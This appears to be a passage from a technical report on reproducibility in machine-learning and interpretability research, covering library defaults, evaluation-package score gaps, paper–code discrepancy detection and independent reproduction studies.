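Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Team B would find the two texts fairly similar, while team A would find them nearly opposite. The example exaggerates the effect, since centring removes only one of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's vectors, but a single direction can still account for a lot of the variation.

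The effect on the probe is easy to calculate. If w is the raw probe, h the raw activation, w′ and h′ their centred versions, and d the number of entries, then

w · h = w′ · h′ + d · mean(w) · mean(h)

The last term is the difference between the teams' scores. It is zero if deceptive and honest texts have the same average entry, since mean(w) is then zero. Otherwise B's probe can use this average to detect deception, but A's cannot. Neither team would have had to choose this difference, because each used its loader's default.

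Upgrading could introduce the same difference within one team's work. According to the migration guide, old hook names still work on TransformerBridge, but according to the compatibility page, they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. If a researcher updates the loading line but forgets that call, the old names will return different numbers with no error if the guide is right, and the script will stop if the compatibility page is right.

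### Libraries that wrap the original model

NNsight, introduced in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), wrapped the original Hugging Face code two years before TransformerLens did. Its drawback is that each architecture keeps its own names, so the layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that standardizes these names, so `layers_output[8]` works on every supported model.

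Dumas argues for wrapping partly because reimplementation causes "numerical mismatch with the original models", but the paper doesn't measure the mismatch. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives one figure, a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the errors in Mixtral's logits in half precision. That is tiny next to the logit difference of 4.276 in the patching demo. However, Mixtral sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a rounding error can change which ones it selects, so an occasional error could be much larger. *Special Cases* suggests skipping weight processing to reduce the problem. Folding is mathematically exact, but computers round the rewritten weights differently.

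Researchers who use a wrapper are exposed to changes in the code it wraps. Starting with version 4.54 of the Transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers returned their activations directly instead of in a tuple, a list-like container. Older scripts used `output[0]` to extract the activations from the tuple. Without the tuple, the same expression selects only the activations of the first text in the batch, often without an error message. Dumas writes that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments" but doesn't name any of them.

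nnterp runs automatic tests when it loads a model, and Dumas reports that they caught this change on the first day. They check that activations have the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that interventions affect the output and that skipping a layer works properly. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs could get past them.

Helper functions also contain methodological choices. When a researcher uses nnterp to get the probability of "London", it tracks the first token of the word both with and without a preceding space. The TransformerLens demo uses only the version of each name with a space, and requires the name to be a single token. Two studies could therefore report the probability of the same word but count different tokens.

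The SAELens library took over support for sparse autoencoders when TransformerLens dropped it in version 2.0. An autoencoder trained on centred activations may perform poorly on raw ones, so a study that reuses an autoencoder needs to match the weight processing as well as the layer. SAEBench provides a common set of tests, which reduces variation in how papers evaluate autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, reports that SAELens now also includes SynthSAEBench, which has about 16,000 synthetic features with known correct values, so researchers can check a method against those values as well as against other methods.

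Some tools can now run on more than one of these libraries. Neuronpedia reports that circuit-tracer, a program for mapping how features affect each other, gained support for NNsight in version 0.3.1. Authors who use it should report which library they ran it on, along with the version.

### One evaluation in three packages

Evaluation packages have the same role for benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found the 21.7-point spread on TruthfulQA by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. They used the same nominal settings in each: the same numerical precision, no worked examples, no randomness in word choice, 300 questions and a seed of 42.

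| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

Inspect gave a higher score than HELM on TruthfulQA and a much lower one on BBQ, so adding a constant won't convert one package's scores to the other's.

Li and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in what each package scores. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares full answers, while Inspect compares letters. They describe HELM as joining the answers to the question and ranking the results. These rules can easily favour different answers. The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to score lower unless the package corrects for length. A letter is a single token, however long the answer it stands for.

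The packages also drew their 300 questions separately. Sampling alone gives the difference between two TruthfulQA scores a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain the 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect but is very unlikely to explain the full 21.7 points. The packages also add different text around each question, and Li and colleagues could not separate these causes without editing the code of all three packages. They call the comparison illustrative, and it covers one model. Differences in scoring are still a plausible explanation, because changing only the scoring rule in their own code moved the same model's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points.

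Each package fixes some of these choices in its benchmark definition, and users can't change them through the settings. An evaluator who copies the settings into a different package may therefore still get a very different score.

### Library use as a measure

Searching released code for evidence of shared tooling can be automated and takes far fewer resources than running experiments. There are four kinds of evidence, and they support different conclusions.

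| Evidence in the code | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program imports the library | Common tooling | Version, settings, and whether the main experiment uses the library |
| A file pins the exact version | Common defaults and common bugs | Settings that the authors changed |
| The loading command and any overridden defaults | Weight processing and numerical precision | Prompts, hook points, metric and analysis |
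| The authors used a fork, a modified copy of the library | A possible departure from the shared code | Whether the modification affects the result |

Comparing only imports can greatly overstate agreement between papers. Suppose ten papers import TransformerLens, and six use HookedTransformer with its defaults while four use TransformerBridge with its defaults. Every pair uses the same library, but only 21 of the 45 pairs (47%) process weights the same way.

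The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads GPT-2 through a modified version of HookedTransformer, folds the layer norm, and switches off the centring of the unembedding. A search for imports would find none of these details, but a closer reading of the code does. The loading command doesn't mention the centring of the writing weights, so that setting takes its default value. A reader has to know the library version to find out what the default was.

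Many projects specify only a range of versions. For users of Python 3.8 or 3.9, the TransformerLens installation instructions give the requirement `transformer_lens~=2.0`, which accepts any release of version 2. Two projects with this same requirement can therefore run different code if they installed the library on different dates.

Download counts are even less informative about methods. DepScope's *transformer-lens*, an entry in a software package index, listed 19,350 weekly downloads in April 2026, but automated tests and repeated installations can inflate such figures. Literature reviews rarely give enough detail about methods either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls TransformerLens a key practical tool, but for each study it recorded only the architecture, technique, model size and code availability, not library versions or settings.

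Even when two studies use exactly the same library, the researchers must still decide what to measure after training and what would count as proof, and they often disagree about these decisions. TransformerLens lists *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, among the research that has used it. Chughtai and colleagues disagreed with Stander and colleagues on both decisions in a dispute about permutation networks.

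### When a shared library is wrong

A bug in a shared library can give all its users the same wrong number, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Updates to TransformerLens have corrected several errors that affected the models themselves. According to a copy of its changelog at Safety CLI, a security service for software packages, version 2.2.0 "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and is strongly recommended for everyone. Researchers who used earlier versions were presumably studying slightly inaccurate copies of some models.

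Version 2.8.1 corrected the position encoding of the Llama 3.1 models, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. These models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its attention vectors. For pair i in a vector of d entries, the angle is

angle = position × base^(−2i/d)

TransformerLens had used the wrong base for Llama 3.1's rotary position encoding. The release note doesn't give the earlier value, but the base can change the encoding considerably. For example, with d = 128 and i = 32, a token at position 1,000 rotates by 10 radians if the base is 10,000 and by 1.4 radians if it is 500,000. Two teams that studied Llama 3.1 in the faulty version would have got matching results from a model that encoded positions differently from the one Meta released. Version 2.15.1 included another fix to Llama's position encoding.

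Changed defaults can also create differences between studies that would otherwise match. In version 2.9.0, TransformerLens stopped adding a start-of-text token to the prompts of Bloom models by default. A probe that averages over all tokens would include one fewer vector after the change. The notes for these releases list what the maintainers fixed, but not which published findings the errors affected.

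Running the original Hugging Face code has not removed the risk, because the adapters and the weight processing are still separate code. The TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records a mistake in how compatibility mode handled certain constants in the attention layers. On GLM models the program crashed, as the search objective did in Mahale's circuit experiment, so the mistake was visible and could not produce a wrong result. On Starcoder2 the program kept running and returned log-probabilities that were off by up to 0.032, just above the project's tolerance of 0.03. The project's verification runs missed the mistake because they skipped the only tests that used compatibility mode.

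An error of 0.032 would rarely change a conclusion, but the same set of changes records a much larger error on VaultGemma, where compatibility mode shifted the logits by 9.6 even with every weight-processing step switched off. The maintainers excluded the model from the relevant tests and noted that the problem needed more work.

Researchers can catch many of these errors by running a few prompts through both the library and the original model and comparing the output probabilities. This doesn't test the hook points, because the output will still be correct if a hook returns the activation of the wrong layer.

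Comparing activations across libraries is a better test of the hooks. Neuronpedia did this for interp-engine, a library it wrote from scratch with 34 standard hook points. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* checking more than 50 models against other engines and Hugging Face, and finding several incorrect outputs in the other engines. The announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, but Neuronpedia has released the comparison scripts, so others can repeat the checks.

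A second library is most useful when many papers depend on the first. If nine teams use a faulty library and a tenth writes its own code correctly, the tenth team's result will look like the outlier. Rerunning one of the nine experiments with a different library would help show which result to trust, although independently written programs can share errors.

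## Comparing code with code and code with papers

When two programs for the same method give different results, researchers can look for the cause by comparing their code. They can also compare a program with the paper that describes it, to see whether a reader of the paper would know what ran.

### Ways to compare two programs

The simplest comparison is a text diff, which lists the lines that differ between two files. It works well on two versions of one program, such as a fork and its original, but poorly on programs that two teams wrote separately. Here is a difference-of-means probe in one line:

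```
w = D.mean(0) - H.mean(0)
```

And here it is in three:

```
sum_d = sum(v for v in D)
sum_h = sum(v for v in H)
direction = sum_d / len(D) - sum_h / len(H)
```

D and H hold the activation vectors for the deceptive and honest texts. The two versions share no lines, but they return the same vector apart from rounding.

The opposite can happen too. In an invented example, each text has three tokens and each token's activation is a single number. Two programs differ only in the line that pools these activations. One has `h = acts[-1]`, which takes the last token's activation, and the other has `h = acts.mean(0)`, which averages all three.

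| Step | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, deceptive text | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Activations, honest text | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Pooled value, deceptive text | 4 | 2 |
| Pooled value, honest text | 0 | 2 |
| Probe w | 4 | 0 |

The first probe separates the two texts, while the second gives every text a score of zero.

Comparing syntax trees avoids some false alarms. A syntax tree represents a program as nested operations, such as a subtraction whose two parts are averages, and leaves out spacing and comments. A tool can also ignore variable names. It would still treat the two versions of the probe as different, because one calls a ready-made averaging function and the other adds and divides. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way.

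Neither kind of diff shows which settings a program used. Researchers can find most of them by printing the resolved configuration, which lists the values the program ends up with after combining its defaults, configuration files and command-line options. If the default batch size is 32 and a launch script changes it to 8, the resolved configuration shows 8. But it leaves out anything the programmer wrote directly into the code, like the pooling line above.

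Role matching pairs the parts of two programs that do the same job, such as the filter that drops bad data or the function that computes the loss (the quantity training is meant to reduce). A reader can then compare two loss functions even if they have different names and are in different files. The matching requires judgement, because one team may split a job across three functions while another team does it in one.

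The most detailed comparison is to give both programs the same input and compare the numbers after each step. In the table, the numbers match through the activations, so the difference must be in the pooling. This method works even when the two teams write code very differently, but it tests only the inputs the researcher tries. For example, if the programs shorten long prompts differently, tests on short prompts won't reveal it.

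Two programs that implement the same method rarely produce exactly the same numbers, because rounding depends on the order of operations, so (A + B) + C can differ slightly from A + (B + C). *A Practical Guide to Reproducible ML Research* (Hager, 2025) cites work by Hung Viet Pham and colleagues in which accuracy differed by 2.9% between training runs with the same seeds. Researchers therefore need a tolerance for such differences, which they can base on how much the results vary across repeated runs of one program.

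### What reinforcement learning researchers found

Much of the evidence on whether code differences matter comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers use some of the same algorithms to train language models from human feedback (RLHF).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three implementations of the TRPO algorithm, associated with papers from 2015, 2016 and 2017. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with its standard error, on two simulated movement tasks. All runs used the same network size.

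| Implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| 2016 | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| 2017 | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The 2017 code did worst on HalfCheetah and best on Hopper. Five runs is a small sample, and when Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one configuration into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. But the gap between 1,939 and 205 is about six times its standard error. Some of that gap may come from other default settings, which the team generally did not change.

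*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examines code to explain why PPO outperformed TRPO, an older algorithm. Both improve an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, in small steps. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. PPO replaces that limit with clipping, which takes less computation. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher scores.

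The standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper left out or barely mentioned. They include scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and drawing the starting weights in a particular way. One changes the loss of the value network, which predicts future reward. If V is the prediction, V_old the previous prediction and T the target, the loss in the paper is (V − T)². The loss in the code is

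max[(V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)²]

When V_old = 1, V = 2, T = 3 and ε = 0.2, the loss in the paper is 1, and training pushes V up towards 3. The code clips V to 1.2, which gives a loss of 3.24. A small change in V leaves the clipped value at 1.2, so training does not push V up or down.

Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine additions in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking tasks, with five seeds per combination and the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, the falling learning rate and the starting weights all had a significant effect, and the agents needed them to reach the highest rewards in the experiment. The paper did not list the new value loss among these, although it looks the most like a change to the algorithm, so someone who had read only the diff could easily have misjudged which additions mattered most.

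The team then ran PPO without the additions and TRPO with similar ones. The additions affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did, and they explained most of PPO's advantage. The distance between successive PPO policies tended to grow throughout training without the additions, but with them it peaked about halfway and then fell. Researchers who compared the standard code for each algorithm would have credited the clipping with gains that came mostly from the additions.

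Shengyi Huang and colleagues did similar work on RLHF with PPO in 2023, when they rebuilt OpenAI's early RLHF code. One detail they documented concerns the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε. PyTorch corrects the estimate for having started at zero and then adds ε, whereas TensorFlow's version adds ε to the uncorrected estimate. If β is the decay rate of the estimate, TensorFlow's ε at step t has the same effect as a PyTorch constant of

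ε / √(1 − βᵗ)

With the usual β of 0.999, this is 32 times ε at the first step and 1.3 times ε at step 1,000. Two teams could therefore report identical optimizer settings but take quite different early steps where gradients are small.

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a larger scale. They first identified 23 papers, published from 2017 to 2024, that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. They then gave five popular PPO implementations the same hyperparameters and trained five agents per implementation on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 in total. Three of the implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%.

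The three better implementations performed about equally well on average, but their scores differed significantly on nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such results in 56 tests at the 5% level, and only four of the nine would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Hundal and colleagues read the code of these three PPO implementations and found three differences, which they removed one at a time, retraining each time. The two that concerned gradients had no noticeable effect. The third was outside the PPO algorithm, so a diff of the PPO files alone would not have shown it. OpenAI's Baselines, the original PPO code, used a game library that let an episode run past 108,000 frames, while the other two used a library that stopped it there. With the same limit, the average Baselines score on the game Atlantis fell from 2,088,141 to 848,218, close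 to the others' 881,192 and 946,388.

The fix removed the significant differences in score on three games but left those on six others unexplained. On ChopperCommand, Baselines still scored 914 when the others scored more than 5,500. The team found the cause on only a third of the games, even though it was looking for differences between the implementations and could retrain the agents to test each one.

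The team also repeated three experiments from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), in which Riashat Islam and colleagues had compared settings for the DDPG algorithm. With a different DDPG implementation, the batch size that had performed best still did. But the original best network size no longer outperformed one of its two alternatives, and the original best reward scale no longer outperformed either alternative. Hundal and colleagues describe these two outcomes as flipped, though the advantage disappeared rather than reversed. With five agents per setting, the team could also have missed a small advantage.

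### Comparing code with its own paper

A paper–code discrepancy is a conflict between the method in a paper and the method in its released code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, tested whether language models can find such conflicts. They count a conflict only if it is meaningful, so that the code does not faithfully reproduce the method in the paper. They distinguish three types:

- Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes, such as a different kind of normalization.
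- Paper omission: the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out. This is an undisclosed choice that the released code happens to reveal.
- Code omission: the paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In one example, the paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by a factor and adds a shift. The code first passes the factor and the shift through a sigmoid function, which forces them to lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the layer in the paper, the layer in the code therefore can't multiply by 2 or add −1.

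The definition excludes ordinary bugs and standard engineering details, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It also excludes default hyperparameters that differ from the paper's, provided users can set the paper's values. This keeps trivial cases out of the dataset, but anyone who leaves those defaults unchanged will still run a different experiment from the paper's.

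Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked for real discrepancies between papers and their code in 10,636 issues posted on 1,890 code repositories and in 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. After several rounds of filtering by language models and by hand, 92 discrepancies from 72 papers remained. They used GPT-5 to create another 543 by altering the code of 204 papers, for a total of 635. Because the real discrepancies come from papers in which someone had already noticed a problem, the dataset can't be used to estimate how common discrepancies are.

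Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and listed the discrepancies it found. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). Paper omissions were the hardest to detect. Other types can be found by checking the code against the paper's description, but finding an omission requires judging which of the many details in the code the paper should have mentioned. The models also did worse on longer inputs.

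When the researchers withheld the paper, the top models still found about half as many real cases as they did with it. They may have relied on summaries in the repositories or on having seen the paper in training. The test may therefore overstate how well these models would do on a new paper, and most of them scored lowest on the most recent papers.

The discrepancies the models reported were usually real. In a manual check on 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were valid. There were 129 confirmed discrepancies in total, more than six per paper, whereas the dataset lists an average of 1.3 real cases per paper. GPT-5 found 51% of the 129, but its true detection rate may be lower because there may be discrepancies that no model found.

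*Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) attributes many of the missed cases to searching in only one direction. A single model tends to take a claim from the paper and look for it in the code, so it misses steps that the paper leaves out. The paper's system, also called Dude, uses several agents (language models that can search files and pass results to each other). Some extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others extract important steps from the code and look for them in the paper.

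Searching in both directions produces more false alarms. A sentence in a paper often allows several implementations, and an agent may assume one of them and report any other as a conflict. Dude therefore sends each disputed claim back to an agent that rereads the paper and makes the claim more precise, normally for up to two rounds. Code also contains many steps that no paper needs to mention, so other agents filter them by relevance. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits matters in a paper about compressing models but usually not in one about a new architecture.

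The table shows results on the 92 real cases, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

| System | Discrepancies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents searching both ways, without Dude's checks | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude processed only 7% more text than the single agent. Across four language models, its largest average gain was on paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points. Dude accounts for only part of the improvement from 46.7% in the earlier study to 80.4%, since a single agent with the newer GPT-5.4 found 58.7%. The two studies also used different models to judge the answers.

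Liu and colleagues then ran Dude on 20 papers from recent leading conferences. It reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single agent. Published papers with public code evidently contain discrepancies that nobody had catalogued, but the team chose the 20 papers itself, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common discrepancies are across the field.

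### Contradictions in 36 recent papers

Wang and colleagues applied role matching to 36 machine-learning papers, separately from their reproduction experiment. For each result, AI agents wrote down what the paper specified before looking at the code. They then found the part of the program with the same role, such as the function that computes the loss. They recorded a contradiction only if the paper was explicit and the code did something else. Of the 293 findings, 238 were contradictions, 44 concerned parts missing from the code, and 11 concerned choices the paper left open.

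The 238 contradictions affect 669 tasks, where a task is one measurement in a paper's main tables. A single contradiction can affect many tasks. For example, a different loss function affects every model trained with it. Hyperparameters and training objectives account for 41 contradictions each, data for 40, architecture for 33 and evaluation procedures for 30.

One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its main program, training scripts and 171 stored manifest files use 0.001. In another case, the paper's training objective uses the length of an error vector, ‖e‖, and the code uses its square. The gradient of ‖e‖ with respect to e always has length 1, but the gradient of ‖e‖² has length 2‖e‖. An error of length 10 therefore produces a gradient 100 times as large as an error of length 0.1 under the code's objective, while the two gradients are equally large under the paper's.

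No human validated these findings, and Wang and colleagues caution that they are not error rates. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked reports, 70% to 95% were valid, depending on the model. If the same range applied here, about 170 to 225 of the 238 findings would be real. This estimate is rough because the two studies define a discrepancy differently. For example, Baumgärtner and Gurevych would exclude any of the 41 hyperparameter findings in which users can set the value given in the paper.

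Wang and colleagues also did not measure how much each contradiction changes the results. A contradiction does not show whether the paper or the code is right, since the paper may contain a typing error or the authors may have changed the code after their experiments.

### What a comparison of alignment papers would require

None of these studies compares code across several alignment papers. To compare ten papers that use a difference-of-means probe, for example, researchers would need the commit that produced each published result, the library versions and the resolved configuration. A repository often contains several scripts and later edits, so they should first check that the script they picked reproduces the published number.

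They would also need to agree in advance on a list of roles. For a probe, these could be building the prompts, tokenizing them, reading the activations, pooling, computing the direction, choosing the layer and scoring. Dude's results suggest filling in the list from the code as well as the papers, because the steps that the papers omit are the most likely to differ unnoticed.

The programs could then process the same texts with one small model that all ten can load. The texts should include awkward cases, such as very long prompts, blank tokens and unusual line endings. Once two programs split a text into different tokens, all the later values will probably differ, so the researchers would have to give both programs identical values at the start of every step to test each role separately. Ten programs form 45 pairs, but the team would need only ten adapters if each one exported a program's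 values in a common format.

To find out whether a difference matters, the researchers could replace one role in a program with another team's version and check whether the paper's conclusion still holds, much as Hundal and colleagues did with the frame limit. If AI agents did the matching, people would need to check a sample of the reported differences. They would also need to check a random sample of the code in which the agents reported none, because a missed difference would otherwise count as agreement.

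## Reproduction by independent researchers

Comparing code can show that two programs differ, but not whether a published finding depends on the difference. Someone has to repeat the study to find that out. If an independent researcher does this, the attempt also shows how well an outsider can work out what the original authors did.

### What a match or a mismatch means

A rerun tests the released materials, so it can succeed even if the code doesn't match the paper. In a survey, Collberg and colleagues tried to obtain and build the code behind published research. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) points out that they checked whether the code would run, but not whether it did what the papers described.

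Even a rerun can require new choices. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) uses the released materials of 18 studies that used commercial language models. When those materials left out a software library that the program needed, the researchers chose a suitable version themselves. A rerun can therefore use all of the original study's code and still have a different configuration.

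A reimplementation tests the paper's description of the method. Suppose a paper on a deception probe doesn't state how tokens were pooled, and a second team averages over all of them. If the second team gets the same result, either the first team averaged too or the choice makes little difference here. Either case counts as implementation-level agreement, at least for that result. If the results differ, pooling is only one of several possible causes.

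### One person's attempts at 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) analysed his attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He used standard libraries but wrote the rest of the code himself, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%).

Raff normally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. When a paper claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude, he only had to match the order of magnitude, so a claimed 700-fold speed-up passed if he measured 300-fold. When a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published ones. Two programs with different settings could easily pass these tests, so the 63.5% measures agreement on findings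 rather than on configurations.

The rate may also be too high because of which attempts Raff counted. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it. This kept the test independent, but it also removed cases in which he got stuck and looked at the code, many of which would otherwise have been failures.

Some of the successes also relied on more than the paper. Raff reports in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, that he emailed 50 authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. A reply can supply choices that the paper didn't disclose. If all 22 successes depended on the replies, the published text was sufficient for only 140 of the 255 papers, or 55%. The replies may have mattered less, because authors who answer questions may also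 write clearer papers.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was associated with success. Ten associations were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters, were easy to read or had fewer equations per page. Detailed pseudocode was no better than none, and a terse list of steps that referred to other parts of the paper was worse. Success was not significantly associated with the year of publication or with whether the authors had released their code.

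Readability had the strongest association with successful reproduction. But Raff scored readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method, so the score partly reflects how the attempt went. The result for hyperparameters is more convincing because another reader could check whether a paper lists them.

Someone other than Raff might have got quite different results. He could not reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but he thinks specialists could have, so he regards his estimate as a lower bound. His sample also ends in 2017, before the language models that alignment researchers now study.

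### Success with and without the authors' code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent at most 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, using the original authors' code whenever they could find it.

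| Materials available | Papers | All finished experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced 86% of the papers with code and 33% of those without. The sample is small, and a gap this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time even if code made no difference.

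An experiment "agreed" if it led to the same conclusion, even with different numbers. The team judged only the experiments it finished. For the five papers with code that count as full successes, the team finished about 19 of 55 experiments, and one of these papers qualified with only one experiment out of ten. The 86% is therefore the share of papers for which at least one result held up.

Released code helped Gundersen and colleagues but was not clearly associated with Raff's success. These findings are compatible because Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, while Raff avoided it. Code lets researchers work around an ambiguous description, but it does not make the description clearer. Gundersen and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 papers in their study described the implementation ambiguously.

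Problems with data were the clearest sign that a reproduction would fail. The team couldn't reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset didn't match the one in the paper, or any of the four that didn't explain how the data was split for training and testing. It did reproduce all four papers whose code didn't specify the random seeds, and about four of the six that left out experimental settings or hyperparameters.

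Gundersen and colleagues conclude that the quality of code documentation matters little as long as the authors share the code, but the evidence for this is weak. The team could find most code problems only when authors had released their code, and it reproduced six of the seven papers with code. Code problems were therefore bound to appear mainly in papers that it reproduced. The team also fitted a statistical model to rank the problems, but 22 papers are too few to rank 20 types of problem reliably.

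The time limit also makes some failures hard to interpret. The team spent the full 40 hours on each of 12 papers without finishing the experiments, and an attempt that stops at 40 hours might have succeeded at 50. Raff and colleagues describe Raff's 2021 proposal to treat replication as a matter of time and effort instead of a yes-or-no question. Under that model, an unfinished attempt would show only that the paper takes more than 40 hours to replicate.

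Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's 63.5% reproduction rate is too high, because he chose papers that suited his own software library and gained experience with related methods as he went. They also write that the rate rose to 84% after he contacted authors, but by Raff's own account, 84% is roughly the success rate for only the 26 papers whose authors replied.

### Missing hyperparameters

Raff found that papers that listed their hyperparameters were easier to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues found no such link, possibly because researchers rerunning the code can find missing values in it. In *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*, Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023) examined 142 replications published in the peer-reviewed journal ReScience C. The replicators reproduced the original results in 115 cases (81%), partly reproduced them in 13 and failed in 14.

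Studies that replicators couldn't reproduce lacked hyperparameter details 19.9% more often than the others, and lacked code 15.8% more often. These differences are rough because only 14 studies failed completely, so a single paper can change that group's percentages by seven points. For half of the original studies, the hyperparameters were scattered among the text, the code and the software's defaults. Replicators who took the values from the text failed at a higher rate than those who took them from the code. One possible explanation is that papers often misstate their settings, as comparisons of papers with their code suggest.

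Fostiropoulos and colleagues also examined 204 code repositories. Keeping the hyperparameters in one configuration file had a correlation of 0.15 with success, and combining several software frameworks had one of −0.20. These correlations account for only about 2% and 4% of the variation in success, so neither habit is a strong predictor. Because 132 of the repositories belong to the replicators and only 72 to the original authors, the first correlation may simply mean that well-organized replicators succeed more often.

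When hyperparameters are missing, a replicator has to search for new ones, and the search method can change the result even if the replicator's program is correct. Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested six search methods on a benchmark for which researchers had already tried every option. Random search overestimated the performance of one type of network by 6%, while an adaptive method called TPE overestimated it by 198%.

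The 81% success rate isn't directly comparable with Raff's 63.5%. Replicators chose which papers to attempt and which attempts to submit to the journal, and at least some of them used the original code.

### Reproducing alignment findings

Noël rechecked two conflicting studies of evaluation awareness using both kinds of reproduction. Reanalysing the released scores, which was close to a rerun, largely confirmed the correlation with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues had reported. A reimplementation with new probes, new prompts and other models gave correlations that were positive in some cases and negative in others. The reported correlation was therefore fairly sound, but the general claim that larger models are more aware of tests didn't hold up.

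Follow-up studies often change the conditions as well as the code. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) distinguishes between reaching the same conclusion with independently developed materials and extending it to new conditions, such as other test problems. Several well-known follow-ups on steering vectors and sparse autoencoders test new conditions. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites Tan and colleagues, who found that a direction that was accurate as a probe didn't steer the model reliably, and Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes based on sparse autoencoders fail on data unlike their training data. These results limit what one can conclude from the methods, but they don't show whether another team could build the same vector or autoencoder from the original paper.

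Joshi and colleagues' own study shows how a result can change when researchers repeat a procedure. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and asked whether each was worded more strongly than its method could support. For example, a probe can show that information is present in the activations, but a paper might say that the model "encodes" it, which suggests that the model uses it. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the first classification in an interactive session with human oversight. By this count, 53.5% of the claims could be read as too strong.

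The team then had seven language models classify the same claims again with the same written rules and a fixed prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, flagged 41.9% this time. The choice of papers can't explain the drop, because the claims were the same. The two sessions differed in prompt, tools and human oversight, and Joshi and colleagues didn't test which of these mattered.

The share of claims judged to go too far ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models. The models' ratings of what kind of evidence each method provides agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the strength of the wording, alpha was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the team had set in advance as substantial agreement. The finding that "roughly half" of claims go too far therefore depends on who or what reads them. The test was also easier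 than an independent reproduction, because the same team supplied the claims and the rules.

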